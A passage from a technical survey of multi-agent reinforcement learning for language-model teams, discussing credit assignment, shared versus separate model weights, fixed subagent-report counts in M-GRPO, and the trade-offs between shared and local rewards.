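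Role rewards can also conflict once they reach the same model. In UnityMAS-O's repeated search, the planner earns $F(a_0)$, the $F_1$ of the first answer. After the next search, the answering agent earns $F(a_1)$, and the search, summary and update agents each earn the improvement. Suppose a learner ignored the roles and credited the first answer with every reward in the run. The total would be

$$F(a_0)+F(a_1)+3\,[F(a_1)-F(a_0)]=4F(a_1)-2F(a_0).$$

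A worse first answer would then raise the total, because it leaves more room for improvement. UnityMAS-O records which role earned each reward, so a designer can keep the planner's credit separate.

In practice, sharing weights has done little harm. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several documents, *UnityMAS-O* reports a best $F_1$ of 0.522 with one shared 3-billion-parameter model and 0.529 with four separate ones. The shared model learned more slowly. In Feng and colleagues' tests, sharing weights also prevented the collapse that GRPO caused with separate 7-billion-parameter models. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the task.

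### A changing number of subagents

An orchestrator may call a subagent twice in one run and ten times in the next, which makes the runs hard to compare fairly. M-GRPO therefore uses a fixed number of subagent reports per run. The experiments set it to eight, which should be enough for about 99% of runs. The program copies reports at random when a run has too few and drops some when it has too many.

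Every run then has the same total weight, but the report in a one-call run counts eight times as much as each report in an eight-call run. A report that leads the orchestrator to stop early therefore gets a larger update, whether the answer is right or wrong. ReMA's division by the number of turns had a similar effect and contributed to the lazy agents described earlier. Dr. MAS instead counts each call once, which gives runs with many calls more influence.

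Hong and colleagues found that their aligned version learned better than an earlier one. But the earlier version also trained on data from older policies, so the alignment may not explain all of the improvement.

Even when the number of reports is equal, the reports may answer different requests. *MAS-OPD* points out that runs on the same task diverge as the agents interact, so ordinary GRPO compares messages written in different situations. A subagent given an easy request can look better than one that handled a hard request well.

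Zhao and colleagues avoid this by having each agent write four candidates from the same prompt at every turn. They compare the candidates and continue the run from the one with the highest reward. This holds the context fixed, as factoredness requires. But each candidate's reward covers only the current turn, so it misses later effects that C3's continuations would capture. Later agents also train on the best of four messages, which may be better than the single message they will receive in use.

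### Shared or local?

A shared reward always agrees with the team's goal, but a less noisy local reward can be more useful when each run is expensive. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time with a good report and 50% with a poor one. If the team runs once with each report, the results differ half the time, and in 40% of those cases the poor report looks better. Optimas's graders disagreed with the expected team reward on an average of 22% of pairs, so a grader of that quality would be more reliable for a single comparison. Over many runs, though, the shared reward's random errors average out, while a grader's systematic mistakes do not.

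Experiments that directly compare local and team rewards have had mixed results. A local reward beat the team reward in the wildfire simulator, where treating cells near the fire usually helps the team. It did badly in Agogino and Tumer's changing environment, where the rovers kept competing for the same points.

For language-model teams, the closest comparisons test a shared reward against credit based on each agent's effect on the team. SHARP and C3 beat methods that used only a shared reward, although C3's lead nearly disappeared when messages could be longer. These results support rewarding agents for their contribution to the team, but they don't show that a judge's grade of each agent's own work would do equally well.
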